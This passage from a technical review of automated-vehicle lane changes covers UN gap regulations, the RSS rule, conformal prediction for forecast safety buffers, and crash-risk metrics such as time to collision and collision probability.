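RSS has a separate formula for sideways distance, which allows each vehicle to accelerate sideways towards the other during the response time and then requires it to stop its sideways movement. A situation is dangerous only when the vehicles are too close both along and across the road. The rear vehicle brakes if the distance along the road became unsafe last, and both vehicles stop moving sideways towards each other if the distance across it did.

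With a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and no extra clearance, the example car would come too close under RSS to a neighbour in the centre of the next lane about 1.0 s before its own centre crossed the line. Its side would already be 20 cm over the line. RSS would therefore react to a cut-in at about the same point as the UN cut-in rule, long after a good classifier could have raised an alarm.

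RSS is attractive because it comes with a proof that vehicles do not collide if they all stay within the limits and respond as required. But the limits describe the behaviour of human drivers, who have not agreed to follow them. Limits wide enough to cover a distracted driver produce distances like the 165 m above, which are not available on a busy motorway. Narrower limits make lane changes possible, but the proof no longer covers drivers who exceed them.

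### Which margins depend on a learned forecast

The table breaks down the 62.9 m that the automated vehicle needed when it switched on its indicator, and adds the vehicle from two lanes away.

| Part of the margin | Distance | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Gap left at the end | 25.0 m | Fixed by the rule |
| Delay before braking | 3.2 m | Assumed reaction |
| Braking until the speeds match | 10.7 m | Assumed braking |
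| Closing between indicator and line | 24.0 m | Forecast of the follower's speed |
| Space that a third vehicle might enter | None set | Forecast of its lane change |

A better prediction model can't reduce the first three parts, because they depend on the speeds at the line and on values that regulators chose. Those values include a margin for bad driving. In the example, the follower could start braking 3.5 s after the lane changer reaches the line, instead of 0.4 s, and still just avoid contact. If the follower accelerated at 0.5 m/s² for two seconds to discourage the lane changer, then braked at 3 m/s², the remaining gap would be 8.4 m.

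The fourth part depends on the forecast, but the measurement at the line corrects most errors before they become dangerous. Adding a statistical buffer to this part would mainly prevent abandoned lane changes. The last part has no fixed distance and no reliable later check, because the third vehicle may start to move over after the automated vehicle has begun crossing. Accurate prediction therefore matters most for the third vehicle, which some models, such as Deo and Trivedi's, leave out of their input.

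### The objection that traffic rarely offers such gaps

In February 2020 Germany asked to change the formula in Regulation 79. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), Germany argued that the formula ignores how the vehicles' speeds change and "therefore requires gaps that under some traffic conditions don't usually occur". Germany added that systems already on the road under EU exemptions had a good safety record and would need changes with no apparent benefit. It proposed that manufacturers write their own formula, provided they kept to the safety principle. According to an agenda item on GlobalAutoRegs, such a formula could account for the lane changer's acceleration or the approaching vehicle's braking.

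The gaps required by Regulation 157 are hard to find in dense traffic. When everyone is driving at 60 km/h, the automated vehicle needs 16.7 m behind it and 26.7 m ahead. Adding its own length of 4.5 m gives a gap of 47.9 m. A lane in which every gap was that long would carry about 1,150 vehicles an hour, while a busy motorway lane can carry around 2,000. Human drivers accept much smaller gaps. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 8.9% of lorries' mandatory lane changes left a time to collision under 2 s, which at a speed difference of 8 m/s means less than 16 m.

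The proposed remedy would have helped less than implied. If the lane changer in the first example accelerates at 1 m/s² after reaching the line, the required distance falls only from 38.9 to 37.8 m, because the one-second gap it has to leave gets longer in metres as it speeds up. The saving is larger when the approaching vehicle is faster: at 36 m/s, just under the formula's cap of 130 km/h, the distance falls from 49.6 to 46.5 m. In the dense traffic at 60 km/h, accelerating would make almost no difference, since the speeds already match and the one-second gap accounts for the whole distance.

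A formula that relied on the approaching vehicle braking early would also replace an assumption set by regulators with a manufacturer's prediction that the other driver will yield. Following drivers in Chen and colleagues' recordings often did not yield.

The published session reports contain no detailed rebuttal. In September 2020 the UN working party asked Germany and the Netherlands, which had commented on the proposal, to revise it together. The United Kingdom called for a review of the lane-change rules. Car makers had separately asked for a tolerance on the critical distance. They withdrew that request in February 2021, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021) records, and the working party adopted the rest of their proposal. GlobalAutoRegs' amendment history, which runs to September 2025, lists no new formula.

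Later rules address part of the objection. Regulation 157 requires the system to account for its own acceleration and lets it start a lane change when it predicts that a gap will open. That can help in dense traffic, where a gap often appears only after the indicator comes on. Regulation 79 allows at most 5 s between the driver's signal and the crossing, and in that time a follower that slows at 1 m/s² opens up 12.5 m.

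### The 2026 regulation on automated driving

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185. The regulation is not yet in force and cannot take effect before late December 2026, because countries in the underlying agreement have six months from notification to object, and it fails if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

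According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Regulation 185 relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) and on-road monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A British proposal of May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply that level of safety. They could compare the system with a reference driver model or set requirements for the system's behaviour.

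A manufacturer that relies on a learned forecast for a lane change would have to defend the forecast in its safety case. Average displacement error would be weak evidence. The manufacturer would need to show how often the forecast overestimated the gap, by how much, and how hard the following driver had to brake as a result.

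## Safety buffers computed from prediction uncertainty

The UN rules don't specify how certain a forecast of free space must be, so a manufacturer can add a buffer to the required gap. This is an extra distance that covers the forecast error in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. To set the buffer's size, the planner needs an estimate of the likely error, but a model's own estimate is often poor.

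### Uncertainty about the driver and about the model

A forecast can be uncertain because the driver might do several things (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has learned from too few similar cases (epistemic uncertainty). More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. For example, a million more recordings might improve the model's predictions of how drivers behave at roadworks, but they would not show whether one particular driver behind a lorry will pull out.

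An ensemble measures both kinds. It consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starts. If network $k$ of $K$ predicts a mean position $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ with covariance $\Sigma_k$ (the two-dimensional version of a variance), and $\bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}}$ is the average of the means, then

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\Sigma_k+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\boldsymbol{\mu}_k-\bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}})(\boldsymbol{\mu}_k-\bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}})^{\top}$$

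The total variance of the predicted position is the average of the variances the networks predict, which measures uncertainty about the driver, plus the variance between their predicted positions, which measures disagreement between the networks. Suppose three networks place a car 148, 150 and 152 m ahead after five seconds, each with a standard deviation of 2 m. The average variance is 4 m² and the variance between the predictions is 2.7 m², so the total variance is 6.7 m² and the standard deviation is 2.6 m.

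*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) computes the spread in the X-TRACK model's predicted positions by drawing random values of acceleration and yaw rate and running each draw through the model's equations of motion. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of networks also cut the average displacement error (ADE) on the highD dataset from 0.56 to 0.44 m. But close agreement among the networks is only weak evidence that a forecast is reliable, because networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake.

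### From a covariance to a buffer

If the errors follow a bell curve, the ellipse of positions $\mathbf{p}$ with

$$(\mathbf{p}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{p}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\le k^2$$

contains the true position with probability $1-e^{-k^2/2}$. For 95%, $k$ is 2.45. With standard deviations of 2 m along the road and 0.4 m across it, the ellipse reaches 4.9 m ahead of and behind the predicted position and 1 m to each side. The planner enlarges it by the dimensions of the two vehicles and keeps its own path outside. For the gap to a new follower, only one direction matters, because a follower that is further back than predicted does no harm. A buffer of 1.64 standard deviations, or 3.3 m, is then enough for 95%.

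An overconfident model makes these buffers too small. If the true standard deviations are 1.5 times the predicted ones, the ellipse contains only 74% of the true positions, and the one-sided buffer fails in 14% of cases instead of 5%.

A single ellipse can also fail when its covariance is correct. If a driver stays in lane with a probability of 80% and otherwise ends up 3.5 m to the left, in the centre of the next lane, the mean is 0.7 m to the left and the standard deviation is 1.4 m. The usual 95% interval then runs from 2.04 m on the right to 3.44 m on the left, which is 6 cm short of the centre of the next lane. The interval therefore contains the outcome only 80% of the time and misses every lane change.

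One remedy is to predict a set of possible manoeuvres. Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees*, cut NGSIM recordings from US-101 into more than 140,000 three-second pieces and found 17 typical ways of departing from steady driving. They used a network to mark which of the 17 are possible, and lowered its thresholds until it missed no manoeuvre in a held-out set of 63,786 pieces. The network then missed 0.016% of manoeuvres in new data, and the theory gave an upper limit of 0.039% on the miss rate with 99% confidence. However, the theory assumes that the pieces are independent, and NGSIM contains only about 9,200 vehicles, so each must have supplied at least 15 pieces on average. The limit is therefore less certain than the calculation suggests.

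### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the size of a buffer from measured errors. It does not require a bell curve or a good model. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the model on one set of recordings and keep another, the calibration set, out of training.
2. Calculate an error score $s_i$ for each of the $n$ calibration cases, for example the distance between the predicted and true positions.
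3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted share of failures and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $q$.
4. For a new forecast, form the region of all outcomes that would have a score of at most $q$.

With 999 calibration errors and 95% coverage, the rank is $1000\times0.95$, so $q$ is the 950th smallest error. The guarantee is

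$$P(s_{\text{new}}\le q)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any rank among all 1,000 errors, and so has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. A poor model still satisfies the guarantee, but its buffers are large. Coverage of 95% needs at least 19 calibration errors, because with 18 the formula would use the 19th smallest, which does not exist.

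If the automated vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and the new follower at 33 m/s, the UN formula requires a gap of 38.9 m at the line. If the score is the distance by which the forecast placed the follower too far back, and the 950th smallest score is 4.2 m, the planner changes lanes only when it predicts a gap of at least 43.1 m.

That score omits the longer gap that a faster follower needs, which made up most of the shortfall in the earlier example of an accelerating follower. A better score is the whole shortfall, which is the error in the predicted gap plus the error in the required gap. Conformal prediction works with either score, so there is little reason to calibrate a distance other than the one the decision depends on.

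### What exchangeability excludes

The guarantee holds only if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent cases from the same traffic meet this condition, but overlapping windows from one vehicle do not. For example, 999 windows from 50 vehicles may provide little more information than one error from each vehicle. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) therefore uses one random moment from each recorded trajectory for calibration.

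The new case must also come from the same kind of traffic as the calibration data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) notes that it may not if there are changes in traffic density, visibility, social norms or how road users affect one another. The guarantee for a buffer calibrated on dry German motorways therefore does not extend to rain or to a Californian merge.

Even when the condition holds, 95% is the average coverage over all calibration sets that a researcher might have drawn. A company calibrates once, so its coverage is a little higher or lower by chance. The standard deviation of this coverage is 0.7 percentage points with 999 errors in the calibration set and 2.2 with 99. In one test, Contreras and colleagues aimed for a 4% error rate and got 4.4%.

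### Planning, merging and motorway forecasts

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) uses such regions in a planner that replans at every step and carries out only the first part of each plan. Both tests used pedestrians and a 95% target. In simulated crowds, with 2,000 calibration trajectories, the regions contained the whole path in 498 of 500 test cases. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs.

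The CARLA planner differed slightly from the one in the proof. The team used the smallest of the buffers it had calculated for different moments, let the planner break the distance rule with a penalty when it would otherwise have had no solution, and calibrated for 30 of the 60 steps in each run. It is encouraging that only one failure occurred, but the theorem does not explain that result.

Merging is closer to a lane change. Bang, Dave and Malikopoulos (2024), in *Safe Merging in Mixed Traffic with Confidence*, trained an LSTM on exiD to predict when a vehicle on the motorway would reach each of ten possible merging points. They used 500 trajectories for calibration and 100 for testing, with a target of 90%. The true times fell within the predicted range 91.28% of the time. Their planner adds the conformal bound $C$ directly to the required time headway $\delta$:

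$$|\hat{\tau}-T|\ge\delta+C$$

where $\hat{\tau}$ is the other vehicle's predicted arrival time and $T$ is the automated vehicle's own. Calibrating a time at one point is economical, since the merging vehicle needs no guarantee about the rest of the other vehicle's path. Bang and colleagues state that the 90% applies to all surrounding vehicles together, but they calibrate each vehicle separately. A merge between a new leader and a new follower depends on both forecasts, and two ranges of 90% guarantee only 80% between them.

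Chugh and Dorn calibrate the covariances from their highway model. They measure each error in units of the predicted spread and use these scores to set one factor that scales every ellipse at a given horizon. More uncertain forecasts therefore keep larger buffers. With 685 calibration cases and a 95% target, the regions contained 95.39% of the true positions for the ensemble and 95.72% for dropout, a method that needs less computation and switches off random parts of a single network. Before calibration, most of the regions were too wide, so wasted space was a bigger problem than overconfidence.

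The calibration set has the same balanced mix of manoeuvres as the original X-TRACK data. Real traffic has far fewer lane changes, so it is not exchangeable with the calibration set. The resulting buffers are probably too wide for ordinary traffic, which is safer than being too narrow.

A model can also have correct average coverage without predicting higher uncertainty for the cases where its errors are larger. The correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.33 for the ensemble and 0.05 for the diffusion model of Neumeier and colleagues, although the diffusion model had the lowest calibration error of the three models before any correction.

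### Calibrating the plan that the vehicle chooses

A planner that picks the best-looking of several gaps tends to pick one whose length was overestimated. If ten gaps are equally long and each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 m, the gap predicted to be longest is on average 4.6 m shorter than predicted. A buffer calibrated on randomly chosen gaps is therefore too small for the gap the planner picks.

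*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) calibrates a safety correction after the planner has chosen a path. In each calibration drive, the planner picks one of 15 candidate paths, and the method measures how far the predicted clearance to other road users exceeds the actual clearance over the next 4 s. The conformal quantile of these errors is the correction, and the method certifies a path if its predicted clearance minus the correction is at least zero. The 300 drives came from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with half used for calibration and half for testing.

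The nominal score is the clearance in a single predicted future. The risk-aware score is the average of the worst 10% or 30% of clearances across many sampled futures. The table shows the results with the worst 10%.

| Target | Score | Correction | Paths certified | Clearance bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Nominal | 1.43 m | 68.7% | 93.3% |
| 90% | Risk-aware | 0.03 m | 87.3% | 96.7% |
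| 95% | Nominal | 3.66 m | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| 95% | Risk-aware | 0.24 m | 84.0% | 97.3% |

The risk-aware score needs almost no further correction because it is already pessimistic in scenes where something could go wrong, not because it makes the future more predictable. The nominal score requires subtracting 1.43 m in every scene, even when the forecast is nearly certain. This difference is the best argument in these studies for a model that represents several possible futures well, although the coverage guarantee holds without one.

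The 90% guarantee limits the share of all drives in which the method certifies a path that turns out to be unsafe, not the share of certified paths that are unsafe. At the 90% target, one of about 103 paths certified with the nominal score was unsafe, as were three of about 131 certified with the risk-aware score. Zero clearance means only that the vehicles do not touch. Chang and Ahmed claim no guarantee for a vehicle that keeps replanning as it drives.

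### Average coverage can fail on lane changes

Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia (2024), in *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories*, imagine a street where 90% of pedestrians are sober and 10% are drunk. A method with a 90% coverage target can meet it by covering the paths of all the sober pedestrians and none of the drunk ones. The same failure can occur with motorway data. If lane changes make up 3.4% of samples, as in Abouras and Elias's highD data at a 4 s horizon, regions that contain 98.3% of lane-keeping paths and no lane-change paths have 95% overall coverage.

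The direct solution is to calibrate each group separately. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* for 8 s forecasts on nuPlan, a large dataset of city driving. They counted a forecast as correct only if one of its predicted paths stayed close enough to the true path throughout. The areas are averages for one predicted path at one moment.

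| Target | Lane changes | Area | Normal driving | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.7% | 69 m² | 91.1% | 29 m² |
| 90% | 88.3% | 233 m² | 96.9% | 96 m² |
| 95% | 93.7% | 657 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |

The regions for lane changes are larger but still fall slightly short of the two higher targets. A 233 m² region would fill 67 m of a lane 3.5 m wide, and a planner that had to avoid it would have few gaps left in city traffic.

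Separate calibration also needs enough cases in each group. Among 999 randomly chosen highD samples, about 34 would be lane changes, and 95% coverage for them would require using the largest of their 34 errors, so one bad track could set the buffer for every lane change. More fundamentally, a vehicle's group is unknown until it has changed lanes or stayed in its lane. The planner can group cases only by what it observes beforehand, such as road type or whether a classifier has raised an alarm.

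Another approach is to let the interval's width vary from case to case. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) uses conformalised quantile regression, in which a network predicts the upper and lower limits and calibration then adjusts both. Adaptive conformal methods instead adjust during the drive, widening the next interval if the true value fell outside the last one and narrowing it otherwise. Some guarantee coverage only as a long-run average, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. A guarantee averaged over hours of driving gives little protection during a seven-second lane change.

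Zhou and colleagues combine the two ideas. They run the adaptive method on each calibration path, record the largest distance by which the path leaves its band, and widen all the bands by the conformal quantile of those distances. This restores the guarantee for a complete path. The band still grows around erratic road users, but only after they have done something unexpected, which may be too late for a vehicle that has already started to cross the lane line.

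### Coverage over the whole path

A buffer that holds with 95% probability at each moment may fail somewhere along the path much more than 5% of the time. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds this risk by adding up the failure probabilities. With five forecasts, one for each second, all five are guaranteed to hold together at least 75% of the time. The 95% coverage that Chugh and Dorn report applies to each moment separately. Forecast errors tend to persist, so joint coverage is usually better than the bound, but the size of the difference cannot be worked out from the bound alone.

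Lindemann and colleagues divide the accepted failures among the time steps instead. For a 5 s path and 999 calibration errors, the result depends heavily on how finely the path is divided:

| Forecasts per second | Failures allowed at each step | Error that sets the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 990th smallest |
| 5 | 0.2% | 998th smallest |
| 10 | 0.1% | The largest |
| 25 | 0.04% | None, so the buffer is infinite |

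A single score for the whole path avoids this. The error at each step is divided by the typical error at that horizon, measured on separate data, and the largest ratio along the path is the score. If the 950th smallest score is 2.8 and the typical errors are 0.1 m at 1 s and 2 m at 5 s, the buffers are 0.28 m and 5.6 m. For 95% of paths, the error stays within the buffer at every step, however many steps the forecast has.

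Replanning helps too, because a planner that updates its forecast at every step relies mainly on the short-range buffers. In the crowd simulation, this planner found more direct routes than one that followed its first plan to the end. However, the proof assumes that the planner finds a safe plan at every step. A vehicle halfway across a lane line may have no safe plan if the target lane is closing and its old lane is occupied, and the theorem does not apply then.

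### When other drivers react to the buffer

The buffer is calculated from prediction errors in recordings of human drivers. An automated vehicle that waits for larger gaps than they do will meet different behaviour. For example, the driver behind the gap may take its hesitation as an invitation to close up. The buffer then causes prediction errors that differ from those used to calculate it.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a car passes a pedestrian who moves away from it, while the forecast ignores this reaction. A buffer calibrated once, on pedestrians who did not react, had a coverage close to zero against a target of 90%. The example is deliberately extreme, and a pedestrian who steps away from the car can leave the predicted region without being in danger. In a second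 test, with small drones that had learned to avoid one another, standard conformal methods had no collisions.

Their remedy is to recalibrate after each change of plan and add a margin for the next change:

$$r_{\text{new}}=q+\beta\,\lVert\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

Here $q$ is the buffer calibrated under the old plan $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $\beta$ limits how far the other road user's path can shift for a given change in the automated vehicle's plan. Recalibrating with this added margin kept coverage at 90%, with a final buffer 44% larger than the one that failed. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) also recalibrates repeatedly, but without the added margin. In simulations with two and three road users, it improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. Its guarantee applies once the buffers have stopped changing, but the theory ensures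 this only when the other road users' reactions are mild enough.

Both methods assume that a small change in the plan causes a small change in the response. That seems doubtful for a new follower, who may yield to a vehicle that signals now and accelerate past one that signals half a second later. Recalibration also takes a lot of driving. The pedestrian study used 1,000 runs in each round, which is easy to do in a simulator but not on a motorway.

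Fallback control is the more practical response. Contreras and colleagues monitor how much the predictions in an ensemble disagree and use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold. When disagreement exceeds the threshold, the planner drops the learned forecast and avoids every place the other road user could reach at an assumed top speed. In their simulations, the car never collided with anyone, even when pedestrians ran straight at it.

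The calibration limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the monitor detects unfamiliar ones. On a motorway, the fallback would also rule out most lane changes, because a follower that can accelerate at 2 m/s² for five seconds may be 25 m further forward than a constant-velocity forecast predicts. Staying in lane is usually a good response, but a vehicle that has already crossed the line needs a different fallback.

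### Usable gaps lost to the buffer

A planner can reach any coverage level by making its buffers large enough, but it will then reject most lane changes. In Chang and Ahmed's city data, raising the coverage target from 90% to 95% reduced the number of paths certified with the nominal score by two fifths.

The share of usable lane-change gaps lost to a buffer depends on how gap lengths are distributed. In the earlier example, a lane change at 60 km/h needed a gap of 47.9 m. If gap lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, adding a total buffer of $B$ metres multiplies the share of usable gaps by $e^{-B/m}$. The table applies this formula to a moderately busy lane and a dense one.

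| Total buffer | Usable gaps at 1,000 vehicles an hour | At 1,800 vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% |
| 5 m | 39% | 16% |
| 10 m | 35% | 13% |
| 20 m | 29% | 9% |

The exponential distribution only roughly approximates real gaps, because drivers keep a minimum distance, but it shows why a buffer removes a larger share of usable gaps in dense traffic. A 20 m buffer removes three in ten usable gaps in the first lane and half in the second.

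A vehicle stuck behind a lorry can refuse a gap and wait without harm, but one on a slip road that is about to end has to slow down while it waits, which increases the gap it needs. With followers at 30 m/s, the UN formula requires 31 m behind a vehicle merging at 25 m/s and 85 m behind one merging at 10 m/s. A planner that rejects a gap at full speed for being 5 m short of the buffered distance may therefore need a gap more than 50 m longer a few seconds later.

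## Estimating crash risk from predicted trajectories

A buffer treats all gaps below a set length the same, whether taking one would make the driver behind brake gently or cause a crash. An automated vehicle on a slip road that is about to end has to weigh the risk of taking a short gap against the risk of waiting, so it must estimate how likely a crash is and how severe it would be. Crashes are too rare to provide much training data, so researchers mostly rely on surrogate safety measures, quantities such as time to collision (TTC) that stand in for crashes.

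### Three surrogate measures in one cut-in

Ordinary TTC applies to two vehicles in the same lane, while two-dimensional TTC also covers vehicles whose paths will cross. Required deceleration is the constant braking with which a follower would just avoid contact if the vehicle ahead kept its speed:

$$b=\frac{v_{\text{rel}}^2}{2d}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed and $d$ the distance between the bumpers.

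Suppose the example car makes its 7.5 s lane change at 25 m/s. When it starts to drift, a follower in the target lane is 32 m behind and travelling at 33 m/s. Both vehicles are 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. If neither driver reacts, they touch after 4 s. The required deceleration in the table is calculated as if the car were already in the follower's lane.

| Time since drift began | Distance | Same-lane TTC | Two-dimensional TTC | Required deceleration | True time to contact |
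|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 28 m | – | No conflict | 1.1 m/s² | 3.5 s |
| 1.5 s | 20 m | – | 3.2 s | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 s |
| 2.5 s | 12 m | – | 1.5 s | 2.7 m/s² | 1.5 s |
| 3.75 s | 2 m | 0.25 s | 0.25 s | 16 m/s² | 0.25 s |

Same-lane TTC is undefined until the car's centre crosses the line, and by then the follower would have to brake about twice as hard as a car can. Two-dimensional TTC first shows a conflict 1.3 s after the drift begins. Until then, the car is moving sideways so slowly that, if both vehicles kept a constant velocity, the follower would get past before the car reached its path. Required deceleration is useful from the start, but only if the planner already has a prediction that the two vehicles will share a lane. If the planner applied it to every car in the next lane, each car it was about to overtake would look like a conflict.

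The choice between one- and two-dimensional TTC also matters when both measures have a value. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) cites work in which one-dimensional TTC differed from the higher-dimensional version by roughly 20% even below 1.5 s, a common threshold for a dangerous conflict.

TTC is infinite and required deceleration is zero when the follower is no faster than the vehicle ahead. Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, found that the follower was no faster in 51.2% of 745,540 car-following frames from an expressway in Nanjing. Laughter proposes testing instead whether the vehicles would collide if the leader suddenly braked at 6 m/s² while the follower kept its present acceleration for one second and then braked equally hard. Two cars at a steady 25 m/s would collide in this test if they were less than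 25 m apart, although their TTC is infinite. This matters when a vehicle changes lanes into a small gap at the follower's speed and then brakes for a queue.

In the recordings, 14.7% of all frames led to such a hypothetical collision. This figure measures exposure rather than crash risk because it doesn't account for how often lead vehicles brake that hard.

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. A follower 20 m behind the lane changer takes 0.6 s at 33 m/s, or 0.8 s at 25 m/s, to reach the spot the lane changer is leaving. These values are similar, even though the faster follower is closing at 8 m/s and the slower one is not closing at all if the lane changer is travelling at 25 m/s. As Salah and colleagues point out, observed PET also cannot be used to warn of the event it measures, because its value is known only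 once the second vehicle has arrived. A planner can use a predicted PET instead, but that depends on a forecast, as the other measures do.

### Collision probability from two position forecasts

Surrogate measures that assume constant velocity produce a single value with no indication of how certain it is. With a probabilistic forecast, the planner can calculate how likely two vehicles are to be in the same place at the same time.

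Suppose the automated vehicle's centre is predicted to be 9 m ahead of the new follower's and 1 m to one side in three seconds. The forecasts of the two vehicles' positions along the road have standard deviations of 1.8 m and 2.4 m. If their errors are independent, the lengthwise distance between the centres has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.8^2+2.4^2}=3.0$ m. Two cars 4.5 m long overlap lengthwise if their centres are less than 4.5 m apart in that direction. This threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below the predicted 9 m, so the probability of lengthwise overlap is 6.7%. If the sideways offset has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the probability that the cars also overlap sideways is 94.5%. The collision probability at that moment is therefore $0.067\times0.945$, or 6.3%.

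Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang (2022), in *Probabilistic Risk Metric for Highway Driving Leveraging Multi-Modal Trajectory Predictions*, estimate crash risk by integrating the other vehicle's position density over a rectangle as long and as wide as the two vehicles combined. They treat the automated vehicle's path as known.

Puphal, Ramtekkar and Nishimiya (2025), in *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, instead integrate the product of the two vehicles' position densities. In the example, this gives a density of 0.00016 per square metre for the two centres coinciding exactly, not a probability. Their model partly accounts for the vehicles' size by setting each road user's initial uncertainty to its size. The result is good enough for ranking situations, as they do. Their threshold for a valuable situation is $10^{-9}$, which would be negligible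 as a crash probability.

Both calculations become harder when the planner combines several moments. One common formula is

$$P=1-\prod_k(1-p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the collision probability at step $k$. It treats the steps as independent. If each step has a probability of 6.3%, the total is 28% with five steps and 48% with ten, although dividing the same three seconds more finely does not make the drive more dangerous. Forecast errors persist from one step to the next, so the true total may be not much above 6.3%. Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang avoid the problem by taking the highest risk at any one moment, but this can be too low if separate dangers arise at different times.

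The probabilities also assume that nobody takes evasive action beyond what the forecast includes. Puphal and colleagues allow for this by giving less weight to collisions predicted further in the future. Their avoidance rate is 0.56 per second, so a collision predicted three seconds ahead keeps at most 19% of its weight. The rate is the same for an attentive driver with free space on both sides as for one who is boxed in.

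### Adding the manoeuvre and the severity

In a lane change, most of the uncertainty may be about whether the other car moves over at all. Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang therefore calculate a collision probability for each manoeuvre, left, right or keep lane, and combine them as

$$R=\max_t\sum_i m_i(t)\,c_i(t)\,s_i(t),\qquad s_i=\tfrac12M\left(\frac{M_{\text{other}}}{M+M_{\text{other}}}\,\Delta v_i\right)^2$$

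Here $m_i$ is the probability of the manoeuvre, $c_i$ is the probability of a collision if the manoeuvre happens, and $s_i$ is the severity. $M$ and $M_{\text{other}}$ are the masses of the automated vehicle and the other vehicle, and $\Delta v_i$ is their relative speed. The term in brackets is the change in the automated vehicle's speed if the two vehicles stick together after colliding, so the severity is an energy.

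For two cars of 1,500 kg and a relative speed of 8 m/s, the severity is 12,000 joules. If the other car has a 30% chance of changing lanes and a 6.3% chance of colliding if it does, the risk is 227 joules. At a relative speed of 3 m/s, the severity is 1,690 joules and the same probabilities give a risk of only 32 joules. The metric raises an alarm at 100 joules, so it would flag only the first case, although a crash is equally likely in both. This makes sense for choosing when to brake hard, but a low score does not mean that a collision is unlikely. The formula also leaves out what happens after the collision, for example if a light impact pushes a car into another lane.

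The team tested the metric on 400 simulated cut-ins, 85 of which ended in a crash. The metric classified all 400 correctly and gave a warning 3.43 s before the crash on average. An older version without a learned forecast also classified every case correctly, but its warning came only 2.49 s ahead. Same-lane TTC missed 48 of the crashes and gave 1.31 s of warning for the other 37.

The perfect score is weak evidence because the team set the alarm thresholds on the same 400 cases. The cases are also less varied than one might expect from their number. Each vehicle's speed ranges from 20 to 39 m/s, but whether the vehicles collide depends only on the speed difference. All 85 crashes occur at five speed differences, 1 to 5 m/s. At larger differences, the faster car has already passed. Two-dimensional TTC would have been a fairer baseline than a measure that cannot account for vehicles in the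 next lane.

In a cut-in recorded in highD, the metric's collision probability stayed close to zero even though the human driver braked throughout. The team could explain the braking only by adding extra spread to the forecast, up to 20 m along the road, to represent the driver's perception of risk. The adjusted score therefore describes drivers' caution rather than their crash rate.

### The 2022 reachability study

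*Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a related approach that considers every state a vehicle could reach. The method divides possible positions and speeds into about half a million cells. An LSTM predicts the probability of each acceleration under each manoeuvre. The method then uses these probabilities to calculate how likely the vehicle is to be in each cell, in steps of 0.4 s up to 2 s ahead. The collision probability at each step is the sum of the probabilities of all cells in which the vehicles overlap.

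In 33 simulated cut-ins that all ended in a crash, the new method's estimated collision probability passed 20% an average of 0.76 s earlier than that of a 2009 method that does not predict manoeuvres. In one case, a car travelling at 28 m/s moved into the lane of an automated vehicle travelling at 31 m/s. The new method's estimate passed the 20% mark 1.4 s after the lane change started, and the older method's passed it about 0.8 s later.

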